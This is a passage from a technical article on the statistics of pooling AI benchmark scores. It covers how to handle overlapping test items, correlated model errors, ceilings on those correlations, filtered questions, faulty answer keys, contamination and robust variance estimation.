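covariance of A and B ≈ C × se(A) × se(B) / √(N_A × N_B).

They enter this value in the covariance matrix for every pair of results and apply generalized least squares. Because the matrix has a cell for each pair, the method also works for crossed sharing, where the results don't divide into separate clusters.

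This formula is the earlier one for overlapping scores with the item-level correlation set to 1. For two different language models, the analyst therefore has to multiply the result by their actual item-level correlation. The genetics paper *Genetic association study of childhood aggression across raters, instruments, and age* makes the equivalent adjustment for different measures of aggression in the same children, calculating the expected correlation from both the sample overlap and the covariance of the measures. If two measures were uncorrelated, having the same children in both samples would not reduce precision.

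Leaving out the item-level correlation makes some standard errors too large and others too small. In the earlier example, one model answered 1,000 items and another 500, with 400 in common and an item-level correlation of 0.5. The correct covariance of their scores is 1.0 squared points, but the formula without the correlation gives 2.0.

| Covariance used | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the difference |
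|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 1.37 | 2.74 |
| 1.0 (correct) | 1.54 | 2.35 |
| 2.0 (unadjusted formula) | 1.70 | 1.87 |

Bom and Rachinger describe their covariances as upper bounds, since any difference in study design lowers the true value, and they call the approach conservative. It is conservative for an average with positive weights, but for a difference between two results, an overstated covariance makes the standard error too small. The same can happen to an average with a negative weight, because it is partly a difference. Ignoring the overlap makes the standard error too small for an average with positive weights and too large for a difference, as *MAOS*, UNC's web page for a genetics program, warns.

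The method also depends on knowing C. In *Identifying the potential of sample overlap in evidence synthesis of observational studies*, Zhang, Friede and Mathes (2026) object that this number is rarely available outside genetics and that generalized weights are harder to interpret than ordinary ones. They propose looking for possible overlap in the characteristics that studies report, such as dates, regions and ages. Two studies with no years in common can't share an observation, even if their regions and ages overlap. If all the reported ranges overlap, the studies may share observations. Their method can also find the largest set of studies with no possible overlap. For benchmarks, the equivalent characteristics are version, subject, language and the date each question was added.

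Zhang, Friede and Mathes also show that pairwise overlaps don't determine how many observations all three studies in a set share. An analyst needs this three-way overlap to count the distinct questions in a pool, but not to calculate a standard error, because the variance of a weighted average depends only on variances and on covariances between pairs.

### How well the correction works

Bom and Rachinger tested their weights on simulated meta-analyses in which the true average effect was zero. The most demanding case had 512 results, half of them from samples that shared half their observations. An ordinary random-effects test at the 5% level gave a false positive in 37% to 55% of the simulations, depending on the type of estimate. With generalized weights, the rate was about 6%. The ordinary test's false-positive rate rose with the number of results. With only 32 results and the same degree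 of overlap, it was 8% to 13%.

In the largest simulations, the weights also reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 2.7 to 5.3. The improvement was much greater than in the three-model example because only half the samples overlapped, and ordinary weights gave that half too much influence.

These simulations largely satisfied the assumption that a shared observation has the same effect on both results. They therefore support the method for repeated analyses of the same data but do not test it on different language models. In the reanalysis of 578 real estimates of the effect of public capital, the average changed only from 0.126 to 0.134, but its standard error rose from 0.008 to 0.013.

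Geneticists have more experience with this problem than most researchers because different genome-wide association studies, which test very many DNA variants for a link with a disease or trait, often reuse the same people. In *A general framework for meta-analyzing dependent studies with overlapping subjects*, Han, Sul and colleagues (2013) simulated ten equally precise studies of a variant with no effect. When the studies' errors had a correlation of 0.9, ordinary fixed-effect pooling gave false positives 52% of the time. The design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1 predicts this rate. It makes the true standard error about three times the calculated one, so an average only 0.65 true standard errors from zero looks significant.

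Han and colleagues also analysed seven diseases whose studies all used the same healthy control group. The correlation between any two studies was about 0.4. For studies of equal size that share only their controls, the formula they used reduces to v_b/(v_a + v_b), which is the correlation between two contrasts that share a baseline and have independent errors.

Han and colleagues then "decouple" the studies, replacing the correlated results with independent ones that have larger variances. Each new variance is one over the result's row total in the inverse covariance matrix. In the three-model example, the variances would rise from 160, 240 and 240 to 267, 600 and 400. Ordinary fixed-effect software produces the optimal weights and the correct standard error from the original scores and these variances. The analyst can also enter them in a random-effects program that has no option for covariances.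 In their simulations, this random-effects approach was slightly too cautious, with an average false-positive rate of 3.4% instead of 5%. Decoupling fails when a result has a negative weight, because its new variance would also be negative.

Han and colleagues compared the test statistics of about 397,000 variants with the values expected by chance, using real data for three autoimmune diseases. The ratio of observed to expected values, which is near 1 when the statistics are well calibrated, was 1.86 for ordinary fixed-effect pooling and 1.05 after decoupling. The decoupled analysis used only summary statistics but found the same four regions of the genome as an earlier analysis of the individual data.

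Nguyen, Büyükgöl and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on a much larger scale in *A resource of "bottom-line" variant associations for 1,281 complex traits*. They pooled published studies for 270 combinations of a trait and an ancestry group. Without a correction for overlap, pooling produced 270,492 associations, 83% of which had not reached significance in any single study. With a correction, it produced 45,272.

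To find out how many associations were real, Nguyen and colleagues held back the largest study for each of 97 combinations and pooled the rest. Only 27% of the significant associations from uncorrected pooling were also significant in the held-back study, compared with 84% of those from the largest remaining study alone. The held-back study may have missed some real associations, but that applies to both figures and can't explain such a large gap.

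They also tried to remove overlapping studies by hand and found it impractical. One study of blood fats included about 1.3 million people of European ancestry, over 225,000 of them from a US veterans' programme. The programme's own study had more than 390,000 people of European ancestry, so leaving out either study would lose the participants who were only in that study.

The program they used instead, METAL, estimates the covariances from the test statistics. This works in genetics because most variants have no detectable effect on a given trait. If two studies' statistics are correlated across those variants, the likely cause is shared participants. A pool of benchmark scores has no comparable set of results whose true value is known to be zero.

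### When the correlations are unknown

Studies rarely report the correlations that the model needs, and statisticians have proposed several ways to manage without them. One is to borrow a correlation from studies with individual data for use in the others. Wei and Higgins (2012), in *Estimating within-study covariances in multivariate meta-analysis with multiple outcomes*, recommend borrowing the correlation between the outcomes measured on each person rather than the correlation between the studies' estimates. The correlation between outcomes is easier to find or guess, and the analyst can combine it with each study's own sample sizes. For benchmarks, the analyst can similarly borrow an item-level correlation from a similar pair of models, then use it with the overlap in test items to calculate the correlation between the scores.

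When the overlap is unknown, Wei and Higgins also suggest assuming either that the smaller sample lies entirely within the larger or that each person's inclusion in one sample is unrelated to inclusion in the other. Suppose two papers each use 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions but don't list them. They share between 200 and 600 questions. If both sets were drawn at random, the expected overlap is 600 × 600/1,000 = 360. With an item-level correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores is 0.30 for the expected overlap and between 0.17 and 0.50 for the extremes. If both models score 50%, the standard error of their average is 1.65 points for the expected overlap and between 1.56 and 1.77 for the extremes, so not knowing the overlap makes little difference here.

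Published totals can also limit the possible correlation. Jackson and colleagues mention such bounds for medical risks, and the same idea works for accuracies. If two models answer the same items once each, and one scores 90% and the other 50%, both can be right on at most 50% of the items. Their item-level covariance is then at most 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, and their correlation at most 0.05/(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.33. A default correlation of 0.5 would therefore be impossible for this pair.

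When little is known about the correlations, the analyst can repeat the pooling with different values and see whether the conclusion changes. Jackson and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult with more than two outcomes because there are so many combinations. Using the same correlation for every pair makes the analysis manageable but hides differences between pairs. A Bayesian analysis can instead give the unknown correlation a probability distribution, so that the final interval includes this uncertainty, but the result then depends partly on the chosen distribution.

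Guessing each correlation separately can produce an impossible covariance matrix. Suppose three results, A, B and C, each have a variance of 1, with correlations of 0.9 between A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C. The variance of A − B + C would be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, and a variance can't be negative. Wei and Higgins recommend checking that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which rules out such contradictions. Multiplying all the covariances in a valid matrix by the same number between 0 and 1 keeps it valid, but multiplying them by different numbers may not.

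A valid covariance matrix can also lack an inverse. This happens in Bom and Rachinger's method when two samples overlap completely, because the formula then treats their errors as perfectly correlated. Adding the heterogeneity variance to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible. But if two papers report the same run of the same model, the second result is a copy and the analyst should delete it, because adding heterogeneity would treat the copy as new evidence about how much true values vary.

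Some methods avoid the within-study correlations altogether. One replaces the within-study and between-study correlations with a single overall correlation and estimates it from the data, though Jackson and colleagues report that it becomes unstable when the estimate is close to −1 or 1. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Inference for correlated effect sizes using multiple univariate meta‐analyses*, keep a separate, ordinary meta-analysis for each outcome and estimate only the covariance between the two pooled averages:

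covariance = Σ (wᵢ₁/W₁)(wᵢ₂/W₂)(yᵢ₁ − m₁)(yᵢ₂ − m₂).

The sum covers studies that report both outcomes. For study i, yᵢ₁ and yᵢ₂ are the two results and wᵢ₁ and wᵢ₂ are their weights. W₁ and W₂ are the total weights, and m₁ and m₂ are the pooled averages. If studies with unusually large gains in mathematics tend to have unusually large gains in coding as well, the products are mostly positive and so is the covariance. The analyst can use the covariance to calculate a standard error for the difference between the two average gains.

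Chen and colleagues do not borrow strength across outcomes, because they argue that the right amount cannot be known without the within-study correlations. Their method still requires independent studies. If every paper used the same mathematics benchmark, the standard error from the separate mathematics meta-analysis would already be too small, and adding the covariance would not correct it. Robust variance estimation, which also uses the scatter between studies, likewise requires independent clusters.

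### Software

The mvmeta packages for R and Stata, SAS's Proc Mixed and the Bayesian program WinBUGS all fit the multivariate model, but the analyst has to supply the within-study covariances or correlations. Bom and Rachinger provide Stata and R code that builds the matrix from a spreadsheet of estimates, standard errors, time periods and places, and pools the results. The genetics program METACARPA, developed for *Whole genome sequencing and imputation in isolated populations identify genetic associations*, builds a covariance matrix with one row and column per study.

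These matrix-building tools are designed for years, countries or genetic variants, so they don't fit benchmark results directly. The vcalc function in the R package metafor is a general alternative that builds an approximate matrix from correlations the analyst specifies. For benchmark scores, the analyst can also write a short script that calculates each pair's covariance by multiplying the two standard errors, their item-level correlation and n_AB/√(n_A × n_B).

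## Why the covariance is rarely known for AI evaluations

Pooling with a known covariance matrix is reasonable when an analyst has every model's answers to a large random sample of questions. Published AI evaluations rarely meet these conditions. Papers leave out the answers, correlations differ between pairs of models, many test sets are small, and people often choose questions deliberately instead of at random. The covariance formulas also leave out errors caused by faults in the test itself.

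### Missing item-level answers

Every evaluation run produces the item-level results needed to calculate covariance, but according to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), they are "routinely discarded" once someone has computed the total score. Some papers omit even the number of items. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi pooled results on multi-agent systems, one study gave no item count for the AGIEval benchmark, so he had to enter 100 as a placeholder, and the variances for those results are therefore also guesses.

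The position paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Some of the data comes from older collections such as Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Coverage is uneven, with between 11 and 252 models per dataset, and the archive may not contain the run that a paper reports. If it contains a similar pair of models tested on the same questions, the analyst can use their item-level correlation as a substitute.

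The paper answers two objections to making such releases standard. The first is that they would worsen contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data of later models. According to the paper, developers can filter out only the questions they know about, outsiders could use the data to investigate suspected leaks, and laboratories can restrict access or delay publication. The second is that releases would create extra work. Since the responses already exist, nobody has to run the models again, and the remaining work is mostly converting, checking and uploading files. By the paper's own account, coordinating contributors and maintaining a common archive would still take sustained effort.

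Pooling requires much less data than the full release that these objections concern. To compute a covariance, the analyst needs an identifier for each item and a column of zeros and ones for each model, but not the questions or responses. For a 500-item test, this file would be smaller than most chart files. Even the owner of a secret benchmark could publish it with scrambled identifiers, provided every paper uses the same ones.

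### Correlations that differ between pairs of models

The correlation between models' errors appears to vary from pair to pair, although analysts without item-level answers often assume a single value. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on Stanford's, where it would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

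These percentages are not item-level correlations. Two models that fail exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong options have an agreement of zero and a correlation of 1. An analyst can, however, combine such figures with the accuracies to recover the correlation. If G is the share of all questions on which two models give the same answer, and g is the same share among questions both get wrong, then

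share both get wrong = (1 + G − p_A − p_B) / (1 + g).

Subtracting (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) from this share gives the item-level covariance. On Stanford's leaderboard, G was about 0.69 for pairs of average accuracy, and g averaged 0.60. If two models with those values each scored 70%, both would be wrong on 18% of questions, giving a covariance of 0.09 and a correlation of 0.43. The correlation would be 0.53 if each scored 65% and 0.30 if each scored 75%, so this method requires accurate inputs for the particular pair.

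Item-level correlations can be much higher. *ORQA* (2026), a bank of questions about professional knowledge, reports a correlation of 0.94 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different companies. With that correlation, the average of two equally precise scores is only as precise as the average of 1.03 independent scores. The independence formula overstates the standard error of their difference by a factor of about four. The lowest correlation in the bank was 0.07, largely because of how its makers selected the questions.

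Models from the same developer don't always have more strongly correlated errors. In an experiment on rough numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged each model's answers to a question and compared the resulting errors across 105 pairs of models. The mean correlation was 0.83, or between 0.64 and 0.67 when using methods that limit the influence of questions with extreme answers. Pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. The task had no right-or-wrong scoring, so this finding doesn't refute the leaderboard result, but it is a reason not to assume a higher correlation for same-family pairs on every kind of test.

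### A ceiling on the correlation of two scores

Two accuracies limit how strongly right-or-wrong results can be correlated. If p is the lower accuracy and q the higher one, the item-level covariance is at most p(1 − q), as in the earlier argument about negative weights. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives

ceiling = p(1 − q) / √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ) = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ).

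A model's odds of success are its accuracy divided by its error rate. If OR is the ratio of the two models' odds, the ceiling is

exp( −|ln OR| / 2 ),

which is one over the square root of the larger odds divided by the smaller. For the earlier pair of models at 90% and 50%, the odds are 9 and 1, which gives the same limit of one third.

| Lower accuracy | Higher: 50% | Higher: 70% | Higher: 90% | Higher: 99% |
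|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 70% | – | 1 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 90% | – | – | 1 | 0.30 |

*Highest possible correlation between two models' right-or-wrong results on the same items.*

A given difference in accuracy limits the correlation between two models most when both accuracies are near 0% or 100%. Models at 50% and 60% can have a correlation of up to 0.82, while models at 95% and 99% can't exceed 0.44, even though they are only four points apart.

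Assuming a correlation higher than the two models' accuracies allow makes their comparison look too precise. Suppose models with accuracies of 90% and 50% answer the same 500 items. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, the formula gives their difference a standard error of 1.41 points. The smallest possible standard error is 2.19 points, which occurs when the stronger model solves every item the weaker one solves. A pooled analysis would also give this comparison too much weight.

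Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked the ceiling on the correlation for 474 contrasts between a multi-agent system and a single-agent baseline. An assumed correlation of 0.5 exceeded the ceiling in 4% of them, 0.75 in 15% and 0.9 in 50%. A correlation of 0.5 is impossible once one system's odds of success are more than four times the other's, and 0.9 is impossible once they are more than about 1.23 times the other's. A correlation above 0.8 is therefore a poor default unless the two systems have nearly equal scores.

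Replacing the impossible values with their ceilings barely changed his pooled estimate, because the true effects varied so much between contrasts that the sampling variances had little influence on the weights. In a pool with less heterogeneity, the same mistake would change the estimate more. The ceiling applies only when each model answers each item once.

### Small test sets and scores near 0 or 1

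For right-or-wrong items, the usual variance estimate, p(1 − p)/n, depends on the measured score. Above 50%, a score that is high by luck therefore looks more precise than it is. Suppose two laboratories each test a model on a different 100 items, and its true accuracy is 90%. One reports 86% and the other 94%. Inverse-variance weighting gives these scores weights of 32% and 68%, so the pooled estimate is 91.4%, whereas a plain average would give the correct 90%. For accuracies below 50%, the bias is towards zero.

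Analysts often pool log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to avoid the ends of the accuracy scale, but this reverses the bias. Extreme scores have larger variances in log odds, so the weights in the example swap and the pooled estimate is 89.2%. Weighting by the number of items avoids both biases if the results all estimate roughly the same accuracy.

With tiny test sets, the choice of scale can change the sign of an average. One study in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's collection compared single agents with multi-agent systems on 20 software tasks for each of nine models. The multi-agent systems were 1.7 points worse on average, but their average log odds were higher because one model improved from 1 task to 7, which outweighed other models' smaller losses in log odds.

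The error range is also unreliable in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals based on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. They simulated evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The intervals did worse with fewer items, and using a bootstrap did not fix the problem.

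At a score of 0% or 100%, the formula gives a variance of zero, so a model that solves all 20 items in a test appears to have no estimation error. Its weight in an ordinary fixed-effect pool would be infinite, and its covariance with every other score would be zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which works well near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. For 20 out of 20, both give an interval from about 84% to 100%. The Bayesian method also gives a standard deviation, 4.3 points, which an analyst can use when pooling.

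These remedies work better for a single score than for a covariance. When questions came in groups, neither the ordinary formula nor the clustered one gave correct coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did. For two models tested on the same few items, no non-Bayesian method gave correct coverage. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formulas are fine when their assumptions hold, as on benchmarks with thousands of items. But even a fairly large benchmark can contain small samples. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems.

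Pooling many small test sets brings the distribution of the average closer to normal, which helps with the coverage of confidence intervals. It doesn't remove the bias caused by weights that depend on the scores.

### Items and baselines chosen by their results

The formulas for generalized accuracy treat the items as a random sample, but benchmark makers usually select them. If they take a fixed number from each subject, the mix of subjects doesn't vary by chance, so the usual standard error is somewhat too large. In Mandujano Reyes's regression for six models on MMLU-Pro, leaving out the variance between subjects would reduce the standard error of the average from 0.77 to 0.72 points.

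Selecting questions by model results is more harmful. *ORQA* removed candidate questions that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all answered correctly. The bank's low correlations all involve these models. To see why, suppose only two filter models answer 1,000 candidate questions. Both are right on 450, each alone is right on another 150, and both are wrong on 250. Their correlation is 0.375. Removing the 450 questions that both got right leaves 550, and the correlation becomes −0.375. That value is correct for questions that pass the same filter, but an analyst who used it for another benchmark would get the wrong sign.

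A filter also biases scores. Suppose the makers keep only the questions that model A failed. Another model with the same accuracy p on all candidates, and an item-level correlation φ with A's original answers, can then expect a score of

p × (1 − φ).

Let p be 50%. On the remaining questions, an unrelated model with φ = 0.26 would score 37%, and a closer relative of A with φ = 0.5 would score 25%. A itself would score 0% if the paper uses its original answers, or 15% if the laboratory reruns it and the two runs have a correlation of 0.7. All these models are equally good on the full set, but on the filtered set the unrelated model appears to beat a rerun of A by 22 points. With A as the baseline, every contrast is too high, and the bias is largest for the models least like A. Adding more questions that have passed the same filter would not reduce this bias.

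Such filters are reasonable because questions that every model answers correctly don't reveal differences between models. The filtered score is a valid measure of performance on questions that A finds hard, but it isn't valid for comparing A with other models or for pooling with scores from unfiltered tests.

Baseline scores can be selected too. One study in the multi-agent collection reran its single-agent baselines for each multi-agent system but reported only the best score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the best of six independent runs is on average 1.267 standard deviations above the expected score. Suppose the baseline scores about 60% on 500 items and a third of the score's variance comes from random variation in its answers. The standard deviation between runs on the same items is then 1.26 points. On average, the reported baseline is therefore 1.6 points too high, and every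 contrast between a new system and that baseline is too low by the same amount.

The study also reported a stronger baseline, a vote over five answers, and again took the best of the observed scores. If voting divides the variance between runs by five, the expected excess falls to 0.567 of the single-answer standard deviation, or 0.7 points here, and the gap between the two baselines looks 0.9 points smaller than it is. The ordinary variance formula omits this bias and overstates the random error, because the best of six runs varies less than a single run.

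### Faults that resampling cannot reveal

A bootstrap over items shows how much a score would change if the test had included other questions of the same kind. It can't show how the score would change if the test were corrected, because each resample contains about the same share of faulty questions. Collecting more results with the same faulty test can't show this either.

Wrong answer keys are one example. Suppose 5% of the questions on a four-option test have a wrong key, and models that answer incorrectly are equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. A model with a true accuracy of 90% then scores 85.7%, and one with a true accuracy of 50% scores 48.3%. The better model loses more, so the true gap of 40 points shrinks to 37.3. Every contrast in a pool that uses this test shrinks by the same proportion, about 7%.

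Wrong answer keys can also distort the estimated correlation. Take two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly and whose real mistakes are unrelated. If 5% of the keys are wrong, both models are marked wrong on nearly all the affected questions, and their measured item-level correlation rises from 0 to about 0.47. When both are marked wrong, they give the same answer about 90% of the time, usually because both gave the right answer to a question with a wrong key. This could explain part of the high agreement among accurate models on the leaderboards, but not why agreement also depends on company and architecture.

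Item-level data can help find faulty questions. The position paper on data releases correlated the results of 66 models on each of 567 MMLU questions with their scores on the rest. For one question the correlation was −0.45, so models that did well on the rest tended to get it wrong. A negative correlation may mean that the answer key is wrong or that the question tests something different. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, up to 84% of the questions that statistical checks of this kind flagged had real faults, such as wrong keys, ambiguous wording or grading bugs. That figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the checks missed.

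Test software can also cause a common error. If a program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, or stops models before they finish, it affects every result obtained with it. One study in the multi-agent collection compared systems under several limits on reasoning tokens. At 100 tokens, where the limit cut off the reasoning of both kinds of system, the multi-agent systems won all 16 comparisons, by an average of 7.7 points. At 500 tokens they were about 1.2 points behind, and from 1,000 tokens upwards they were 2.3 to 3.5 points behind. Resampling questions from the 100-token runs would have confirmed the multi-agent advantage, even though it disappeared at higher limits.

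If several laboratories test the same models with different software, an analyst can estimate how much the software affects the scores and include it as a random effect. If every laboratory uses the same program, the data contain no information about its effect, though rerunning a few models with a second program would provide some.

Leaked questions raise scores, but their effect on a contrast depends on the baseline. Suppose a tenth of the questions have leaked, and a model that would otherwise score 60% has learned the answers to all of them. Its score becomes 64%. Comparing it with an older baseline trained before the leak overstates its improvement by four points. If the new system and the baseline use the same underlying model, both benefit, and a true improvement of 5 points, from 60% to 65%, is measured as 4.5 points, from 64% to 68.5%.

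Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, an earlier version of the position paper, suggest watching for shifts in item statistics over time. A question that suddenly becomes much easier than similar ones may have leaked. Total scores alone can't distinguish a leak from a general improvement in models. Stanford AIMS Lab calls contamination an arms race because a benchmark must be public enough to use but private enough to prevent gaming.

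A flaw in a test's design can also make questions depend on each other. The position paper analysed 1,000 questions from Task 15 of bAbI, a test of simple deductions about animals. Models' results fell into three clusters of questions that closely matched the correct answers. In one cluster, nearly every correct answer was "wolf", so a model inclined to say "wolf" would do well on it without making the deduction. A bootstrap that resamples individual questions would treat them as 1,000 independent tests. Resampling whole clusters would be more realistic, but three clusters are too few for a reliable standard error.

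### Choosing a range of correlations

An analyst who repeats the pooling with several correlations needs to justify the range they cover. Item-level answers, published paired standard errors and the ceilings can all narrow that range. Correlations borrowed from an archive should come from similar models on the same kind of test, but not from models used as filters.

The pairs in an archive are not independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studied 703 pairs formed from 38 models, so each model appears in 37 pairs and one unusual model can affect them all. The paper therefore resamples models instead of pairs to calculate intervals. An analyst estimating a typical correlation should do the same, because treating the 703 pairs as independent would make the estimate look far too certain. The spread of correlations across pairs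 also matters, because the correlation for any one pair can be uncertain even when the average is well known.

A simple way to respect the ceilings is to set

ρ_item = λ × exp( −|ln OR| / 2 ),

with the same λ, between 0 and 1, for every pair. At λ = 0, success on an item is unrelated between models. At λ = 1, a stronger model solves every item that a weaker one solves. That is a possible set of results for any number of models, so the ceilings together form a valid correlation matrix, and multiplying them all by one λ keeps it valid. The real ratio of correlation to ceiling may differ between pairs, so measured values should replace the formula wherever they exist, followed by another check that the matrix is valid.

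For models with similar accuracies, the ceiling is close to 1 and λ is roughly the correlation itself. The correlations of Kotawala's pairs, 0.25 to 0.81 with a median of 0.53, are a reasonable starting range. For leading models on a test of one kind of knowledge, the values in *ORQA* justify going up to 0.95. If ten equally accurate models each have a standard error of 2 points on the same items, the standard error of their average is 1.14 points at a correlation of 0.25, 1.52 at 0.53 and 1.82 at 0.81. The independence formula gives 0.63, far below even the lowest of these, so a rough guess at the correlation is much better than ignoring it.

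Assuming a high correlation is cautious when averaging these scores, but a low one is cautious when taking a difference. The difference between two of the ten models has a standard error of 2.45 points if the correlation is 0.25 and 1.23 points if it is 0.81. The analysis should include both ends of the range, especially if the pool contains contrasts, because the same correlation then adds to some terms of the variance and subtracts from others.

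Reporting the correlation at which the conclusion changes is also useful. Suppose the ten models average 3 points above a fixed pass mark. The 95% interval excludes the pass mark only if the standard error is below 1.53, which requires a correlation below 0.54. The median correlation for Kotawala's pairs is almost exactly 0.54, so the result is uncertain. An average of 4 points above the mark would be significant at any correlation, while an average of 2 points would require a correlation below 0.18.

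The analysis has to vary the correlations that could change the result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried item-level correlations from 0 to 0.9 between each system and its baseline, and the pooled log odds stayed between −0.195 and −0.194. This correlation changes only the variance of each contrast, which was small compared with the heterogeneity. When he assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of all contrasts in the same study, the upper end of the 95% interval rose from −0.067 to +0.007. He calls this setting adversarial because it includes contrasts from different benchmarks, but it shows that testing one correlation over a wide range can leave another untested.

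Selection and faulty tests bias the estimate regardless of how the errors are correlated, so they need separate calculations. The analyst can pool the results again after adding 1.6 points to every contrast whose baseline was the best of six runs, removing questions with suspicious statistics, or leaving out one software setup at a time.

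## Robust variance estimation when the covariance is unknown

An analyst who can't calculate the covariances and doesn't want to guess them can use robust variance estimation (RVE). This method groups the results into clusters, usually one per study, and derives the standard error from how much the clusters differ. Errors can be correlated in any way within a cluster, but they must be independent across clusters, which is often untrue when AI studies reuse a benchmark.

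### From residuals to a standard error

The analyst gives each result a weight and calculates the weighted average as usual. Subtracting this average from a result leaves its residual. The analyst then multiplies each residual by its weight, adds up the products within each cluster, squares the cluster totals and adds up the squares. Hedges (2010), in *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates*, gives a formula for the pooled mean that amounts to

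variance = Σⱼ ( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ )² / W²,

where wᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼ are the weight and residual of result i in cluster j, and W is the sum of all the weights.

Suppose five papers each report two gains from a prompting method, every result has a weight of 1, and the average gain is 4 percentage points.

| Paper | First gain | Second gain | Sum of residuals | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 6 | 36 |
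| B | 1 | 3 | −4 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| E | 0 | 2 | −6 | 36 |

The squares add up to 104. Dividing by 10² gives a variance of 1.04 and a standard error of 1.02 points. If the analyst treated every result as its own cluster, the same formula would give 0.77.

The formula contains no covariances because squaring a cluster's total already accounts for them by multiplying each residual in the cluster by every other one. When errors within a paper are positively correlated, its residuals tend to have the same sign and the total is large. Fisher and Tipton (2015) explain in *robumeta*, a paper on software for the method, that the products of one paper's residuals are a very rough estimate of its covariances. The errors in these estimates average out over many papers, and Hedges points out that the analyst needs only this average and never has to estimate each covariance.

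With equal weights and equally large clusters, RVE is nearly the same as averaging the results in each paper and estimating the standard error from the spread of those averages. RVE is more useful in meta-regression, which relates results to characteristics such as benchmark type, because these characteristics can differ within a paper and averaging would hide the difference.

### Working models and the default correlation of 0.8

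Robust variance estimation (RVE) gives valid standard errors with any set of weights if there are enough independent clusters, but good weights make the estimate more precise. The analyst chooses the weights using a working model, which is a rough guess at the covariance structure.

The hierarchical effects model assumes that results from one study have similar true values but independent estimation errors. The model could suit a paper that tests one method on several benchmarks with separate items. Each result gets a weight of 1/(v + τ² + ω²), where v is its estimation variance, τ² is the heterogeneity between studies and ω² is the heterogeneity within them.

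The correlated effects model assumes that results within a study have correlated estimation errors and the same true value. It better fits a paper that compares several similar systems with one baseline on the same items. Each of the study's k results gets a weight of 1/(k(v̄ + τ²)), where v̄ is their average estimation variance, so a study doesn't gain weight just by reporting more results.

Pustejovsky and Tipton's correlated and hierarchical effects model allows for both correlated errors and real variation within studies. They expect it to be the first choice in many applications. Its weights come from inverting the whole working covariance matrix, as in multivariate meta-analysis.

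Any model with correlated errors needs a value for the correlation. The robumeta software defaults to 0.8. *Modelling approaches for meta-analyses with dependent effect sizes in ecology and evolution*, by Williams, Yang and colleagues, mentions a recommendation of 0.5 for that field. Neither value comes from AI evaluations. If the contrasts share a baseline, and the scores are equally noisy with equal item-level correlations, the earlier formula gives 0.5.

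A wrong guess about the correlation mainly makes the pooled mean less precise. Suppose ten papers report ten results each and another ten report one each, every result has a standard error of 2 points, and τ² is 1. If the errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.8, the best weights give the pooled mean a standard error of 0.48, and weights that assume zero correlation give 0.53. With the latter weights, RVE would estimate the standard error at about 0.53, but the ordinary formula would make it too small.

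Pustejovsky and Tipton tested working models in simulations with 30 or 60 studies. Confidence intervals contained the true value at least about 95% of the time, even when the working model was far from the truth. For characteristics that vary within studies, their combined model reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 50% compared with the correlated effects model. The combined model made little difference for characteristics that vary only between studies.

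The assumed correlation can also change the pooled estimate. *IMF Programs and Growth* (2026), a reanalysis of research on International Monetary Fund lending, reports a study-level estimate that falls from 0.163 to 0.095 and then 0.062 as the assumed correlation rises from 0 to 0.5 and 0.8. A higher assumed correlation gives less weight to studies with many results, so the pooled estimate falls if those studies also tend to report larger effects. RVE can't determine which weights are right, because different weights produce averages of different things.

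The split between within-study and between-study heterogeneity is even more sensitive to the assumed correlation. Williams and colleagues found that assuming too high a correlation inflates the estimated variation within studies, and assuming too low a correlation deflates it. Pustejovsky and Tipton had the same difficulty with 1,198 results from 117 studies of alcohol programmes. The average effects were fairly stable for assumed correlations up to 0.8, but the ratio of within-study to between-study variation depended so heavily on the correlation that they declined to interpret it.

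Pustejovsky and Tipton advise choosing the working model based on the structure of the data, preferably before the analysis, so that nobody can try several models and report the most convenient result.

### Corrections for a small number of clusters

The basic formula, often called CR0, underestimates the variance when there are few clusters. It uses residuals from an average estimated from the same results, so the residuals are smaller than the real errors. In Hedges's early simulations, the intervals were good with ten studies of two to five results each. But Fisher and Tipton cite simulations in which intervals for meta-regression slopes were reliable only with more than 40 studies. More than half of the meta-analyses in psychology and education have fewer.

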